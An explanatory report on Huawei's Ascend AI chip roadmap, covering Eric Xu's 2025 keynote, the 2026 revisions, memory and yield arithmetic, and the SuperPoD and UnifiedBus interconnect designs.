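# Huawei's Ascend 950, 960 and 970 roadmap, announced by Eric Xu in September 2025

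## What Eric Xu announced, and the reasoning behind it

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and smartphones, also designs artificial-intelligence chips under the name Ascend. On 18 September 2025, at its annual Huawei Connect conference in Shanghai, the company announced for the first time which Ascend chips it planned to sell over the next three years, when, and in what machines. The speaker was Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), who joined Huawei in 1993 and was then its deputy chairman and rotating chairman. A rotating chairman heads the board and its executive committee for a fixed term. Xu's term ran from 1 April to 30 September 2025, according to Huawei's *Notice on Rotating Chair Tenure*, and he holds the post again from 1 October 2026 to the end of March 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Xu appointed as Huawei's rotating chairman*.

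In his keynote, published as *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) announced four chips: the Ascend 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026, the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 for the fourth quarter of 2028. Huawei would also sell SuperPoDs, its name for thousands of chips spread over many cabinets and connected tightly enough to work as one computer, and SuperClusters, which join many SuperPoDs. The Atlas 950 versions of both were due in the fourth quarter of 2026 and the Atlas 960 versions in the fourth quarter of 2027; Xu announced no machine for the 970. He also said that Huawei now had its own high-bandwidth memory, and he released the specification of UnifiedBus, the protocol that links the chips. The speech also covered the general-purpose Kunpeng processors and the TaiShan SuperPoD built from them, which belong to a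 separate product line.

### Xu's argument

Xu presented all this as the continuation of a case he had made at the same conference a year earlier. He began by repeating five points from 2024, which come to this:

1. AI cannot keep advancing without a sustained supply of computing power.
2. Mainland China will trail in semiconductor process nodes for a relatively long time.
3. A sustained supply can only rest on the process nodes that China can actually get.
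4. AI has become the main source of demand for computing power, and this is changing the structure of computing systems.
5. Huawei will therefore create a new computing architecture and build SuperPoDs and SuperClusters.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area and usually uses less energy per operation. A company limited to an older node is therefore at a disadvantage that better chip design can only partly offset.

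Huawei's handicap is well documented. The first Trump administration put the company on the Entity List, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps this list of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. In 2020 US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, and Ascend production had to move back to mainland China, according to a Caixin article preserved as Global Neighbours' *Huawei Unveils Three-Year AI Chip Roadmap as Nvidia Faces Setbacks in China*. SMIC makes the chips there, as Gordon (2025) notes in *Huawei reveals plans for new Ascend AI chips and superclusters*. Export controls also keep out the Dutch firm ASML's extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. Forrester's *Huawei Connect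 2025* names these machines and Nvidia's high-end GPUs as the two constraints that shaped Huawei's AI effort.

The US government has also targeted the finished chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued four months before the keynote, warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced specific Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and that companies using them risked enforcement action. This gives companies with interests in the United States a strong reason not to buy the chips.

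Xu's claim about how long the manufacturing gap will last is a forecast. In his 2024 speech he tied it to politics, saying that US restrictions on AI chips were "unlikely to be lifted anytime soon", according to the English text carried by Energy Monitor. The 2025 list doesn't mention the United States, and later in the 2025 speech Xu said only that Huawei lacked advanced nodes "for reasons we all know". The forecast has held so far. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, still conceded that the company had limited access to advanced processes, in a company release carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *Huawei Highlights Continuous Innovation, Securing Competitive Edge Through Technological Breakthroughs* (2026). Yu offered a partial workaround called LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic circuits and which Huawei had used in a phone chip.

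Huawei's leaders differ slightly on how far its chips trail American ones. Gordon reports that the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in June 2025 that they were one generation behind. Xu was more pessimistic. Sun (2025), in *Huawei’s Ultimate Weapon is not AI Chips, Says Huawei’s Rotating Chair*, quotes him as telling reporters around the time of the conference that the gap was one or two generations, with no telling how many it might be later.

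Huawei's history explains its judgement that relying on nodes it may not be able to obtain is too risky. Xu told Sun and other journalists that after the 2019 sanctions Huawei had so few Ascend 910 chips that it did not dare sell them to internet companies and kept them for key national industries and public services. Huawei also lost permission to use Intel's protocols for connecting processors. A company with that experience will discount any plan that depends on a foreign supplier's continued goodwill. The reasoning does depend on the forecast, though, because a strategy built around older nodes would look unnecessarily expensive if the controls loosened substantially.

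The roadmap also depends on strong demand for computing power. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had shown that a strong model could be built with much less computing than people had assumed, which seemed to threaten that demand. Xu acknowledged the saving but said that artificial general intelligence and "physical AI" (such as robots) would still need a massive amount of computing. He gave no figures to support this.

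The plan's biggest risk is its assumption that many connected chips can replace fewer, better ones. "You use five chips? I can use ten," Xu said in the interview. He admitted that a single Huawei chip has somewhat less computing power than Nvidia's and uses somewhat more electricity, but argued that this matters less in AI because the work can be split into pieces that run in parallel. He is right up to a point, but Sun writes that adding chips brings diminishing returns once the traffic between them becomes the bottleneck, so the plan depends on the interconnect.

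This approach also demands more from the factories, since using ten chips in place of five requires twice as many good dies from manufacturers that the export controls hold back. *China's Huawei hypes up chip and computing power plans in fresh challenge* (Goh and Pan, 2025), a Reuters report from the day, cites two analysts with different views of this constraint. Wang Shen of the research firm Omdia said that Huawei was using its strength in networking and China's ample power supply to offset lagging chip manufacturing. Tilly Zhang of Gavekal Dragonomics took the announcement itself as a sign that manufacturing capacity was no longer such a constraint on marketing the chips. Zhang inferred this from Huawei's confidence, but a company can sound confident well before its suppliers can deliver.

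### Why arithmetic alone does not make a fast chip

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The chip a customer buys is a package, which may hold several dies and some memory. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT, for instance, use the same die with different memory.

Makers rate AI chips by peak speed, the number of arithmetic operations per second a chip would perform if every circuit were always busy. One petaflops (PFLOPS) is 10^15 operations per second, an exaflops (EFLOPS) is a thousand petaflops, and a zettaflops (ZFLOPS) is a thousand exaflops. The peak depends on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in 8 and FP4 in 4, and halving the length typically doubles the operations per second but reduces precision. Xu therefore gave the 950 two ratings, 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4.

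Memory is rated by its capacity, which is how much data it holds, and its bandwidth, which is how much data it can deliver to the processor each second. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, because ordinary memory is far too slow.

A worked example shows why bandwidth can matter more than PFLOPS. Take a chip with a peak of 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and memory that delivers 4 terabytes per second, which are the figures Xu gave for the 950DT. Let it run a language model with 100 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model, at one byte each. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip has to read all 100 gigabytes from memory:

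- reading: 100 GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 25 milliseconds
- arithmetic: about two operations per parameter, so 200 billion operations ÷ 10^15 per second = 0.2 milliseconds

The arithmetic circuits sit idle for more than 99% of the time, and a chip with ten times the PFLOPS would produce tokens no faster. Operators recover much of the loss by serving many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters yields many tokens. On these numbers reading and arithmetic balance at about 125 tokens per pass. (The real position is somewhat worse, since each user's conversation also takes up memory and bandwidth.)

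This token-by-token stage is called decode. It follows prefill, in which the model processes the prompt and arithmetic takes longer than reading from memory. The chip can process the prompt's tokens together because they are all available from the start, so a prompt of 2,000 tokens needs the same 25 milliseconds of memory reading but 400 milliseconds of arithmetic. Xu gave this difference as the reason for splitting the 950 into two versions. The PR version has cheaper memory and is meant for prefill and for the recommendation systems that choose what shoppers and viewers see, while the DT version has faster memory for decode and training.

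Chips can also sit idle while waiting for data from other chips. A model too big for one chip has to run on several, which repeatedly exchange intermediate results, so a slow link between them wastes time just as slow memory does. Engineers therefore use the fastest network they can build to connect a group of chips, called a scale-up domain, and a slower scale-out network to connect the groups. A SuperPoD is a scale-up domain, and a SuperCluster is many SuperPoDs connected by a scale-out network. Huawei proposes to make up for weaker chips with a much larger scale-up domain.

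### Where Huawei stood in September 2025

Huawei had already launched one such system in March 2025, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD. It links up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, then Huawei's best, for a peak of up to 300 PFLOPS, or about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip. Xu did not state the number format, but he presented FP8 support as new with the 950, so the figure presumably refers to 16-bit arithmetic. Comparing it directly with the later machines' FP8 and FP4 ratings would overstate the improvement. The machine is often called CloudMatrix384, which is the name of the cloud service Huawei runs on it.

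Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these SuperPoDs for over 20 customers by the time of the keynote. 300 full SuperPoDs would contain about 115,000 chips, while a single Atlas 950 SuperCluster, as planned, would use more than 520,000. The 2025 deployments are decent evidence that Huawei can build and sell a scale-up domain of 384 chips, but much weaker evidence that it can do the same with the much larger systems it plans.

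The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 raised doubts about how much computing AI needs, but it also brought Huawei a rush of users for its existing chips. Xu said Huawei Cloud worked around the clock to carry DeepSeek's growing traffic, and the company's research teams were busy until the end of April getting the 910B and 910C to run models fast enough for customers.

Beijing was meanwhile pushing buyers toward Huawei. The day before the keynote, the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed that chip to stay within US export limits, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands, according to Vishnoi and Chan, in *China orders firms to stop buying Nvidia AI chip, FT Says*. Over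 the summer, officials had already discouraged firms from buying the H20, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Law's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) cites unnamed people for the same order, which was not public. It is less certain how broad the order was. Goh and Pan describe a halt to purchases of Nvidia's AI chips in general, and one person in chip distribution told them of an oral instruction to stop buying from Nvidia and sell only existing stock.

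Presidents Trump and Xi were also due to talk that Friday, and Goh and Pan expected people to see Huawei's timing as deliberate. Vishnoi and Chan quote Vey-Sern Ling of the bank Union Bancaire Privée, who thought a complete ban would show some confidence in domestic supply but was still likely a bargaining chip in the trade talks. Either way, Chinese companies that had been relying on Nvidia's export models had a new reason that week to ask what Huawei could sell them, and when.

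### A public roadmap and open software

Huawei announced its move into AI chips in 2018 but said little about them after the 2019 sanctions, so until this roadmap, outsiders mostly learned of new Ascend chips once they existed. TechInsights' *Huawei's Datacenter Chip Roadmap* (2026) treats the publication of detailed plans as itself a strategic shift. Customers have to plan data centres two or three years ahead, and programmers deciding whether to learn Huawei's tools want to know that there will be future chips to use them on. Xu acknowledged this when he called the roadmap a topic of common, "if not the greatest", interest to customers and partners.

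Publishing the roadmap also let Huawei compare its future products with Nvidia's. In its press release on the keynote, Huawei (2025) used its competitors' public roadmaps to support its claim that it would have the world's most powerful SuperPoDs for years to come. The drawback is that anyone can now check Huawei's own dates and specifications.

Xu's offer to customers also included software. After DeepSeek released its model openly, users sent Huawei many complaints and requests about Ascend. Xu responded at an industry meeting in Beijing on 5 August 2025 and repeated the response in Shanghai. He said Huawei would make its money in AI from hardware. CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, is the software layer that lets programs run on Ascend chips. Huawei would publish the interfaces of CANN's compiler and virtual instruction set and make the rest of CANN open source. It would release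 the version for the 910B and 910C by 31 December 2025, and later versions together with their chips. The Mind series of development tools would also become fully open source by 31 December. Huawei's openPangu models would be open too.

As worded, the commitment on CANN makes it only partly open, since outsiders can write programs against a published compiler interface but cannot inspect or change the compiler itself. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) records the timetable that Zhang Dixuan, president of the Ascend business, gave two days after the keynote. CANN's operators, the ready-made routines for common calculations, would be public by the end of September and other core components in December. Zhang also promised outside developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power a year, equal to the peak of five Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs.

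Giving software away makes sense for a company that sells the hardware it runs on, especially if its potential customers have spent years writing code for a competitor's chips. Xu had ruled out the easier option of making Ascend compatible with CUDA. Applying the same reasoning he used for process nodes, he asked in the interview what would happen if Huawei invested heavily in compatibility and CUDA later became incompatible or unavailable.

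## The Ascend chips and Huawei's own memory

Huawei revised the plan a year after Xu's speech. On 17 September 2026 David Wang (Wang Tao), by then the rotating chairman, gave the keynote *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* at the next Huawei Connect. He announced that Huawei was splitting the Ascend 960 into two products. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

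The table below compares the two plans. The 2025 figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*, because the published text of Xu's speech omits several of them. In the last column, the dates for the 960, 970 and 980 come from Huawei, and the specifications come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian report that credits the British site The Register.

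| Chip | Due (2025 plan) | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2 TB/s | Launched in March 2026 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s | Huawei Cloud had planned to deploy it in August 2026 |
| 960 | Q4 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | **960DT**, Q1 2027: 2 (FP8) and 4 (FP4) PFLOPS, 288 GB, 9.6 TB/s, interconnect 2.2 TB/s. **960PR**, Q3 2027: 2 and 8 PFLOPS, 192 GB, 2.4 TB/s, interconnect 2.2 TB/s |
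| 970 | Q4 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2028: 3.6 and 14 PFLOPS, 288 GB, 14.4 TB/s, interconnect 4.4 TB/s |
| 980 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2029: 7.2 and 28 PFLOPS, 384 GB, 38.4 TB/s, interconnect 8 TB/s |

The 2025 figures for the 960 agree with Xu's speech. Xu said a machine with 15,488 of these chips would have 4,460 TB of memory and 34 PB/s of interconnect bandwidth, which comes to 288 GB and 2.2 TB/s per chip. He was wrong to say that every new chip would have more memory than its predecessor and twice the memory bandwidth. On his roadmap, the 970 has the same 288 GB as the 960 and only 1.5 times the memory bandwidth.

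### Which of the revised figures are Huawei's

Huawei's 2026 announcement was much less detailed than the last column suggests. According to *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲* (杨, 2026), Wang gave the two dates for the 960 and the years for the 970 and 980 in the keynote. Wang promised that computing power would keep doubling and that memory capacity, memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth would rise substantially, but didn't give specifications for any individual chip.

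Some of the reported numbers can still be checked against the keynote. Wang described a machine with up to 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, 8 EFLOPS in FP8, 16 EFLOPS in FP4 and up to 1 petabyte of memory. That is about 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 PFLOPS in FP4 per chip, as reported for the 960DT. The memory works out at roughly 250 GB per chip, and rounding could explain the difference from the reported 288 GB. In December, Violante (2026), in *Huawei Ascend 960DT e 980*, still attributed the 288 GB figure to unofficial information.

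The other new specifications have weaker support. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) also puts the 960PR's FP4 speed at double the expected figure, which fits a rise from 4 to 8 PFLOPS. The detailed figures may come from a conference slide, but ServerNews gives no source beyond The Register. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) warns that some of the numbers still need a datasheet to confirm them. The 980's figures in particular are best treated as press reports.

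If the reports are right, Huawei has shifted its emphasis to 4-bit arithmetic. The 970's planned FP8 speed falls from 4 to 3.6 PFLOPS, while its FP4 speed rises from 8 to 14. Customers who run models in 8 bits would get a slightly slower chip than Xu promised.

In calling the 960DT "three quarters early", Huawei is comparing the first of two 960 products with a date that covered both. 董 (2026) points out in *华为全联接大会* that the 2025 plan had a single date for the whole series. 杨 describes the chips as "ready" (就绪) in those quarters, while AsiaOne writes of a launch, and a chip can be ready well before customers receive it in quantity.

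Huawei has met the one deadline that has clearly passed. It released the 950PR on 20 March 2026, within the promised quarter, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. The 950DT may have arrived early. TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) reported in June that Huawei Cloud would deploy it two months before its planned quarter began. Wang said in September that SuperPoDs based on the 950 were in commercial use at scale, but these may use the 950PR, since Huawei had also planned SuperPoD servers with that chip.

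### The 950 design

The component Xu called the "Ascend 950 Die" is a set of four dies. Huawei's architecture white paper for the 950 describes two compute dies and two input/output dies, which handle the connections to other chips. The compute dies have 36 cores in total. Each core has one unit for multiplying matrices, the main computation in a language model, and two units for vector operations, which apply the same step to every number in a list.

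The largest change from the 910C is in the number formats. According to Tom's Hardware, the older chip handles 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers. The 950 adds several shorter floating-point formats:

- **FP8** divides its 8 bits between range (how large or small a number can be) and precision. It has only 256 possible codes.
- **MXFP8 and MXFP4** give each small block of numbers a shared scale factor. This matters most at 4 bits, where a number has just 16 possible codes and could not otherwise cover both large and small values.
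- **HiF8** is Huawei's own 8-bit format. Xu said that its precision was close to FP16's and its efficiency comparable with FP8's.
- **HiF4**, a 4-bit counterpart, arrives with the 960. Xu said it would be more precise than other FP4 formats on the market.

The claim for HiF8 can't be true of the numbers themselves, because an 8-bit format has at most 256 codes and FP16 has 65,536. Xu presumably meant that models lose little accuracy when they use HiF8, which is possible, but he gave no test results for either format.

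Huawei also added SIMT ("single instruction, multiple threads") to the 950's vector units. The 910C uses SIMD ("single instruction, multiple data"), in which one instruction processes a whole block of numbers. SIMD is very efficient for data laid out regularly in memory but awkward for scattered data. In SIMT, many small threads run the same instruction, but each can fetch its data from a different place. Nvidia's GPUs work this way, so this should make the chip more familiar to programmers who learned on CUDA.

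The third change helps with scattered data: the 950 can read as little as 128 bytes of memory at a time, while the previous generation read at least 512. A recommendation system, for example, might look up a 128-byte record for each of thousands of products stored all over memory. The 910C fetches 512 bytes for each record and discards three quarters of them, so its 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth yields only 0.8 TB/s of useful data. The 950PR has half the nominal bandwidth, but it fetches only the bytes it needs and so delivers 1.6 TB/s of useful data. This is the best case for the new chip, since larger records narrow its advantage and long continuous reads reverse it.

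### Why Huawei sells two versions

The earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model shows how much the difference in memory matters. Using the announced figures for both chips:

| Task | Limiting step | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of a 2,000-token prompt | arithmetic | 400 ms | 400 ms |
| One decode step for one user | reading memory | 62.5 ms | 25 ms |

In prefill, the 950PR needs 62.5 milliseconds to read the parameters, but it can read them while it does the arithmetic, so the user notices no difference. The 950DT's faster memory would be idle for about 94% of the time during this stage. In decode, the time spent reading memory limits the speed, so the 950PR produces 16 tokens a second and the 950DT produces 40.

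Serving many users at once helps both chips, but the 950PR needs about 310 tokens per pass to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, compared with 125 for the 950DT. In decode, the 950PR would need about 310 simultaneous conversations, whose stored context would have to fit in the 28 GB left after loading the model. In prefill, a single prompt of about a page supplies enough tokens.

Xu argued that prefill and recommendation can also run with less local memory, because a layered system can keep some of the data elsewhere. An operator who buys both chips in roughly the right proportion can therefore save money on prefill and reserve the expensive memory for decode.

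### Is Huawei's memory really HBM?

Xu said both chips use Huawei's own HBM. The 950PR uses HiBL 1.0, which he called a "low-cost HBM" and said was more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E, recent generations of standard HBM. The 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, which has two and a half times the bandwidth of HiBL 1.0.

Standard HBM shares an interposer with the processor, a layer with very dense wiring that carries thousands of signals over a short distance. The research group Epoch AI thinks that HiBL 1.0 is probably something else, closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory common in phones and laptops. It has three main reasons:

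1. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, produced too little HBM at the start of 2026 for hundreds of thousands of Ascend chips, but it was making LPDDR in quantity. The 950PR was already in mass production.
2. The 950PR has the same 128 GB capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth.
3. A purported image of the 950PR shows what look like memory modules too far from the compute dies for HBM.

The image would be the strongest evidence if it is genuine, because memory placed at a distance from the processor is hard to reconcile with HBM's wiring. The other two points are circumstantial. Epoch AI acknowledges that CXMT may have made a custom or hybrid memory for Huawei that fits neither category, but later in its analysis it calls the memory LPDDR without qualification.

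Another weak clue is that the product Huawei sells, a cut-down 950PR, has 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s, exactly seven eighths of the full figures. That would fit eight modules of 16 GB and 0.2 TB/s each, with one switched off. Modules this slow would be unusual for HBM, since a single stack of HBM2, a standard from 2016, can already deliver 0.256 TB/s.

A teardown, in which engineers open the chip and examine its parts, would settle the question. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix, but it bases its argument about the 950PR on the image and the supply figures. Until someone publishes a teardown of the 950PR, "Huawei's low-cost memory" is a safer description than "HBM" or "LPDDR".

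The 950DT's memory can much more reasonably be called HBM, since its 4 TB/s bandwidth is in the range of real HBM and Epoch AI treats it as HBM. It is less clear that the memory is Huawei's own. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM* noted at the time that Huawei did not disclose how it makes or packages the memory. Epoch AI expects the stacks to come from CXMT and a smaller Chinese firm, XMC, with some smuggled from abroad. If so, Huawei would contribute the specification and perhaps the design.

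The white paper also lists a 96 GB version of the 950DT, which Xu had not mentioned, with the same 4 TB/s of bandwidth. Using memory stacks of eight layers instead of twelve would reduce the capacity this way without changing the bandwidth, and shorter stacks are easier to make. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs shipped in 2026 are the 96 GB version. If so, early buyers are getting two thirds of the memory listed in the roadmap.

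### What the finished chips can do

The first product with the 950PR was the Atlas 350, an accelerator card that plugs into an ordinary server. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* (2026) gives its peak as 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4, with up to 112 GB of memory. Huawei's specification lists the memory bandwidth as 1.4 TB/s. The card's peak is 22% below the 2 PFLOPS in Xu's speech, and its memory capacity and bandwidth are each an eighth lower than planned for the 950PR.

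Huawei's white paper explains the shortfall. The company sells the 950 with different numbers of working cores:

| Version | Cores | FP4, TFLOPS | FP8, TFLOPS | FP16, TFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, top version | 36 | 2,007 | 1,034 | 547 |
| 950PR, full version | 32 | 1,784 | 919 | 486 |
| 950PR, as in the Atlas 350 | 28 | 1,561 | 804 | 425 |

Each core contributes about 56 teraflops (TFLOPS, thousandths of a PFLOPS) in FP4 in all three, so the difference comes entirely from the core count. Only the top 950DT reaches the 1 PFLOPS in FP8 and 2 PFLOPS in FP4 that Xu announced for the whole series. The best 950PR falls short by 8% in FP8 and 11% in FP4. The 950DT also comes in 32-core and 28-core versions.

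Chipmakers commonly sell partly disabled chips. Disabling a faulty core lets them sell the die at a lower price instead of scrapping it. But every 950PR in the white paper has at least four cores disabled, so Huawei seems to have set a standard for this version that many imperfect dies can meet.

The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which reaches 3.2 TB/s, and the new chips are also slower at peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The 910C reaches 781 TFLOPS by Xu's figures, and Tom's Hardware lists up to 800 in FP16. The top 950DT reaches 547, a drop of 30%, and the chip in the Atlas 350 drops 46%. A customer who trains models in 16-bit formats would lose speed by upgrading, unless memory or links to other chips had limited the 910C. Switching to FP8 would give a gain of about a third over the 910C's 16-bit peak.

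Manufacturing is the likely reason. Epoch AI estimates that the 910C has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the 950 has two of about 400. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose less mature process makes large dies risky to make.

A standard formula shows why. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is *e*^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the die's area. SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so take 0.2 as an illustration:

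- At 665 mm², a 300 mm wafer has room for about 106 dies, of which 26% are perfect. That makes 28 good dies.
- At 400 mm², it has room for about 177, of which 45% are perfect. That makes 79.

Both counts ignore the space lost at the wafer's edge. The smaller design yields nearly three times as many good dies, and therefore finished chips, per wafer. A 30% loss in 16-bit speed is a fairly good result for a design with 40% less compute silicon.

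### How the 960 and 970 could double in speed

Huawei can expect little before 2029 from shrinking transistors, the traditional way chipmakers have doubled performance. Epoch AI estimates that the 950 and 960 both use SMIC's N+3 process, with about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. It expects the 970 to move to N+4, which would add only about 20%. Most of the performance increase therefore has to come from putting more silicon in each package, and Epoch AI calls the plan largely a packaging roadmap.

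If the 960 has the same speed per square millimetre as the 950, doubling the 950's FP8 speed takes about 1,600 mm² of compute silicon. That means four dies of the present size, or two of 800 mm², close to the maximum of about 850 mm² that lithography machines can print in one piece. With transistors 1.2 times as dense, the 970 as announced in 2025 would need about 2,700 mm² to reach four times the 950's speed. The reported cut to 3.6 PFLOPS lowers this to 2,400 mm². Better circuit design or a higher clock speed could reduce all these areas.

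Four small dies would preserve the 950's yield advantage but make the package harder to assemble. Each extra die and memory stack adds another chance of failure, and a failure late in assembly can waste all the good parts already in the package. The 960 could still be two 950s put together, although Tom's Hardware rejected that idea, partly because the 960's interconnect bandwidth barely rises. The 950 keeps its external connections on separate dies, so Huawei could double the compute dies without doubling the connections.

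Designers can raise a chip's FP4 rating with relatively little extra silicon, because a circuit that multiplies 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 8-bit numbers. They can add more of these circuits without improving anything else. The reported figures fit this approach. FP4 is about twice as fast as FP8 in the 950 and the 960DT, but about four times as fast in the 960PR, 970 and 980. The 970 could therefore have seven times the 950's FP4 speed with far less than seven times the silicon, but only models that work well in 4 bits would benefit.

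Wang linked the 970 and 980 to what Huawei calls the Tau Scaling Law. Huawei (2026) presented it in May as a principle for improving chips and systems by shortening the time signals take to travel, with less reliance on smaller transistors. Its best-known technique is LogicFolding, which stacks logic circuits. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* gives a schedule in which LogicFolding reaches the Ascend line with the 990, around 2030. If Huawei keeps to that schedule, the 970 and 980 won't benefit from the technique.

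Faster chips will also need faster memory, which Huawei depends on suppliers to provide. Epoch AI infers from the 970's memory bandwidth of 14.4 TB/s that Huawei expects its suppliers to reach a level between HBM3E and HBM4 by the end of 2028. The reported 980 would need 38.4 TB/s a year later, 2.7 times the 970's bandwidth, with a third more memory capacity.

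## SuperPoDs, SuperClusters and the UnifiedBus interconnect

A SuperPoD is meant to work as one computer, and other companies besides Huawei build such machines. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026), a paper on simulating them, also counts Nvidia's 72-GPU rack and Google's 4,096-chip TPU v4 pod as superpods.

In an ordinary server cluster, each server has its own memory, and data moves between servers through network cards. *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, a survey by Tingting Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), reports that the fastest current cards carry 100 GB/s per port, which several chips may have to share. Each Ascend 950 should have 2 TB/s of bandwidth to other chips. A SuperPoD also uses one set of addresses for the memory in all its cabinets, so a processor can fetch remote data by its address.

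These are the plans Xu announced in 2025:

| | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Atlas 960 SuperPoD | Atlas 950 SuperCluster | Atlas 960 SuperCluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | up to 8,192 | up to 15,488 | over 520,000 | over 1 million |
| Cabinets (compute + communications) | 128 + 32 | 176 + 44 | over 10,000 | – |
| Floor area | 1,000 m² | 2,200 m² | – | – |
| FP8 peak | 8 EFLOPS | 30 EFLOPS | 524 EFLOPS | 2 ZFLOPS |
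| FP4 peak | 16 EFLOPS | 60 EFLOPS | – | 4 ZFLOPS |
| Memory | 1,152 TB | 4,460 TB | – | – |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 16 PB/s | 34 PB/s | – | – |
| Due | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 | Q4 2026 | Q4 2027 |

The totals are simply the chip figures multiplied out:

- **Computing:** 8,192 × 1 PFLOPS = 8.2 EFLOPS in FP8.
- **Interconnect:** 8,192 × 2 TB/s = 16.4 PB/s.
- **Memory:** 8,192 × 144 GB = 1,180 TB. Xu's 1,152 TB counts 1,024 GB to the terabyte, while his figure for the Atlas 960 counts 1,000.
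- **SuperCluster:** 64 × 8,192 = 524,288 chips, in 10,240 cabinets.

Xu said the Atlas 960 SuperPoD would have twice the computing power, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth of the Atlas 950, but his own figures give 3.75 times the FP8 computing power and almost four times the memory. Only the interconnect bandwidth roughly doubles, so the bandwidth per PFLOPS of FP8 computing falls from 2 TB/s in the Atlas 950 to 1.1 TB/s in the Atlas 960.

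### How UnifiedBus works

Huawei first had to solve a cabling problem. Xu said that copper cables carry plenty of data but can connect at most two cabinets, while optical cables reach much further but are less reliable. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Huawei paper on a network of this kind, cites an average of five years between failures for a single link. In a machine with 40,000 such links, one would fail about every 66 minutes.

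To make the interconnect more reliable, Huawei handles errors at every layer of the protocol. If an optical path fails, the hardware detects the fault and switches to another path within roughly 100 nanoseconds, without disrupting the application. A chip sending at 2 TB/s would transmit only 200 kilobytes in that time. Xu also said that redesigned components had made the optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range to over 200 metres.

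Xu gave the delay between chips in different cabinets as 2.1 microseconds, compared with about 3 for the best existing technology. He didn't specify the distance, or whether the figure was for a one-way or a round trip. Light takes about 5 nanoseconds to travel a metre of optical fibre, so a round trip through a 200-metre cable takes about 2 microseconds even without any switches. The figure must be for a one-way trip or a cable much shorter than 200 metres.

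UnifiedBus also replaces several protocols with one. A conventional AI server uses PCIe between its central processor (CPU) and AI chips, often a separate link such as NVLink between the AI chips, and InfiniBand or RoCE to connect to other servers. Data has to be converted whenever it moves from one protocol to another. In the design by Liao and colleagues, CPUs, AI chips and switches all use the same type of controller, and chips exchange data directly as peers.

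UnifiedBus also stores far less connection data than RoCE, a common way to access another server's memory over Ethernet. Li (2026) explains in *OpenURMA* that a RoCE card keeps a record for every pairing of a local application with a remote destination. With 1,024 of each, there are about a million records totaling 537 MB, too much to store on the card's chip. UnifiedBus keeps separate records for applications and remote hosts, which need only about 110 KB in total. The controller can then sit beside the processor, which reads remote memory with an ordinary load instruction.

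In Li's simulation, reading 64 bytes from another machine took about 500 nanoseconds with UnifiedBus and 2,186 with RoCE. This is good evidence for UnifiedBus, since Li worked from the public specification and independently of Huawei. But the simulation had only two machines, so it is weak evidence of how the protocol performs when thousands of chips send at once. Li also modelled a CPU doing the reading, so it is unclear how much AI chips benefit. In their survey, Xu and colleagues found no public evidence that programs on the AI chips can access remote memory with ordinary load and store instructions.

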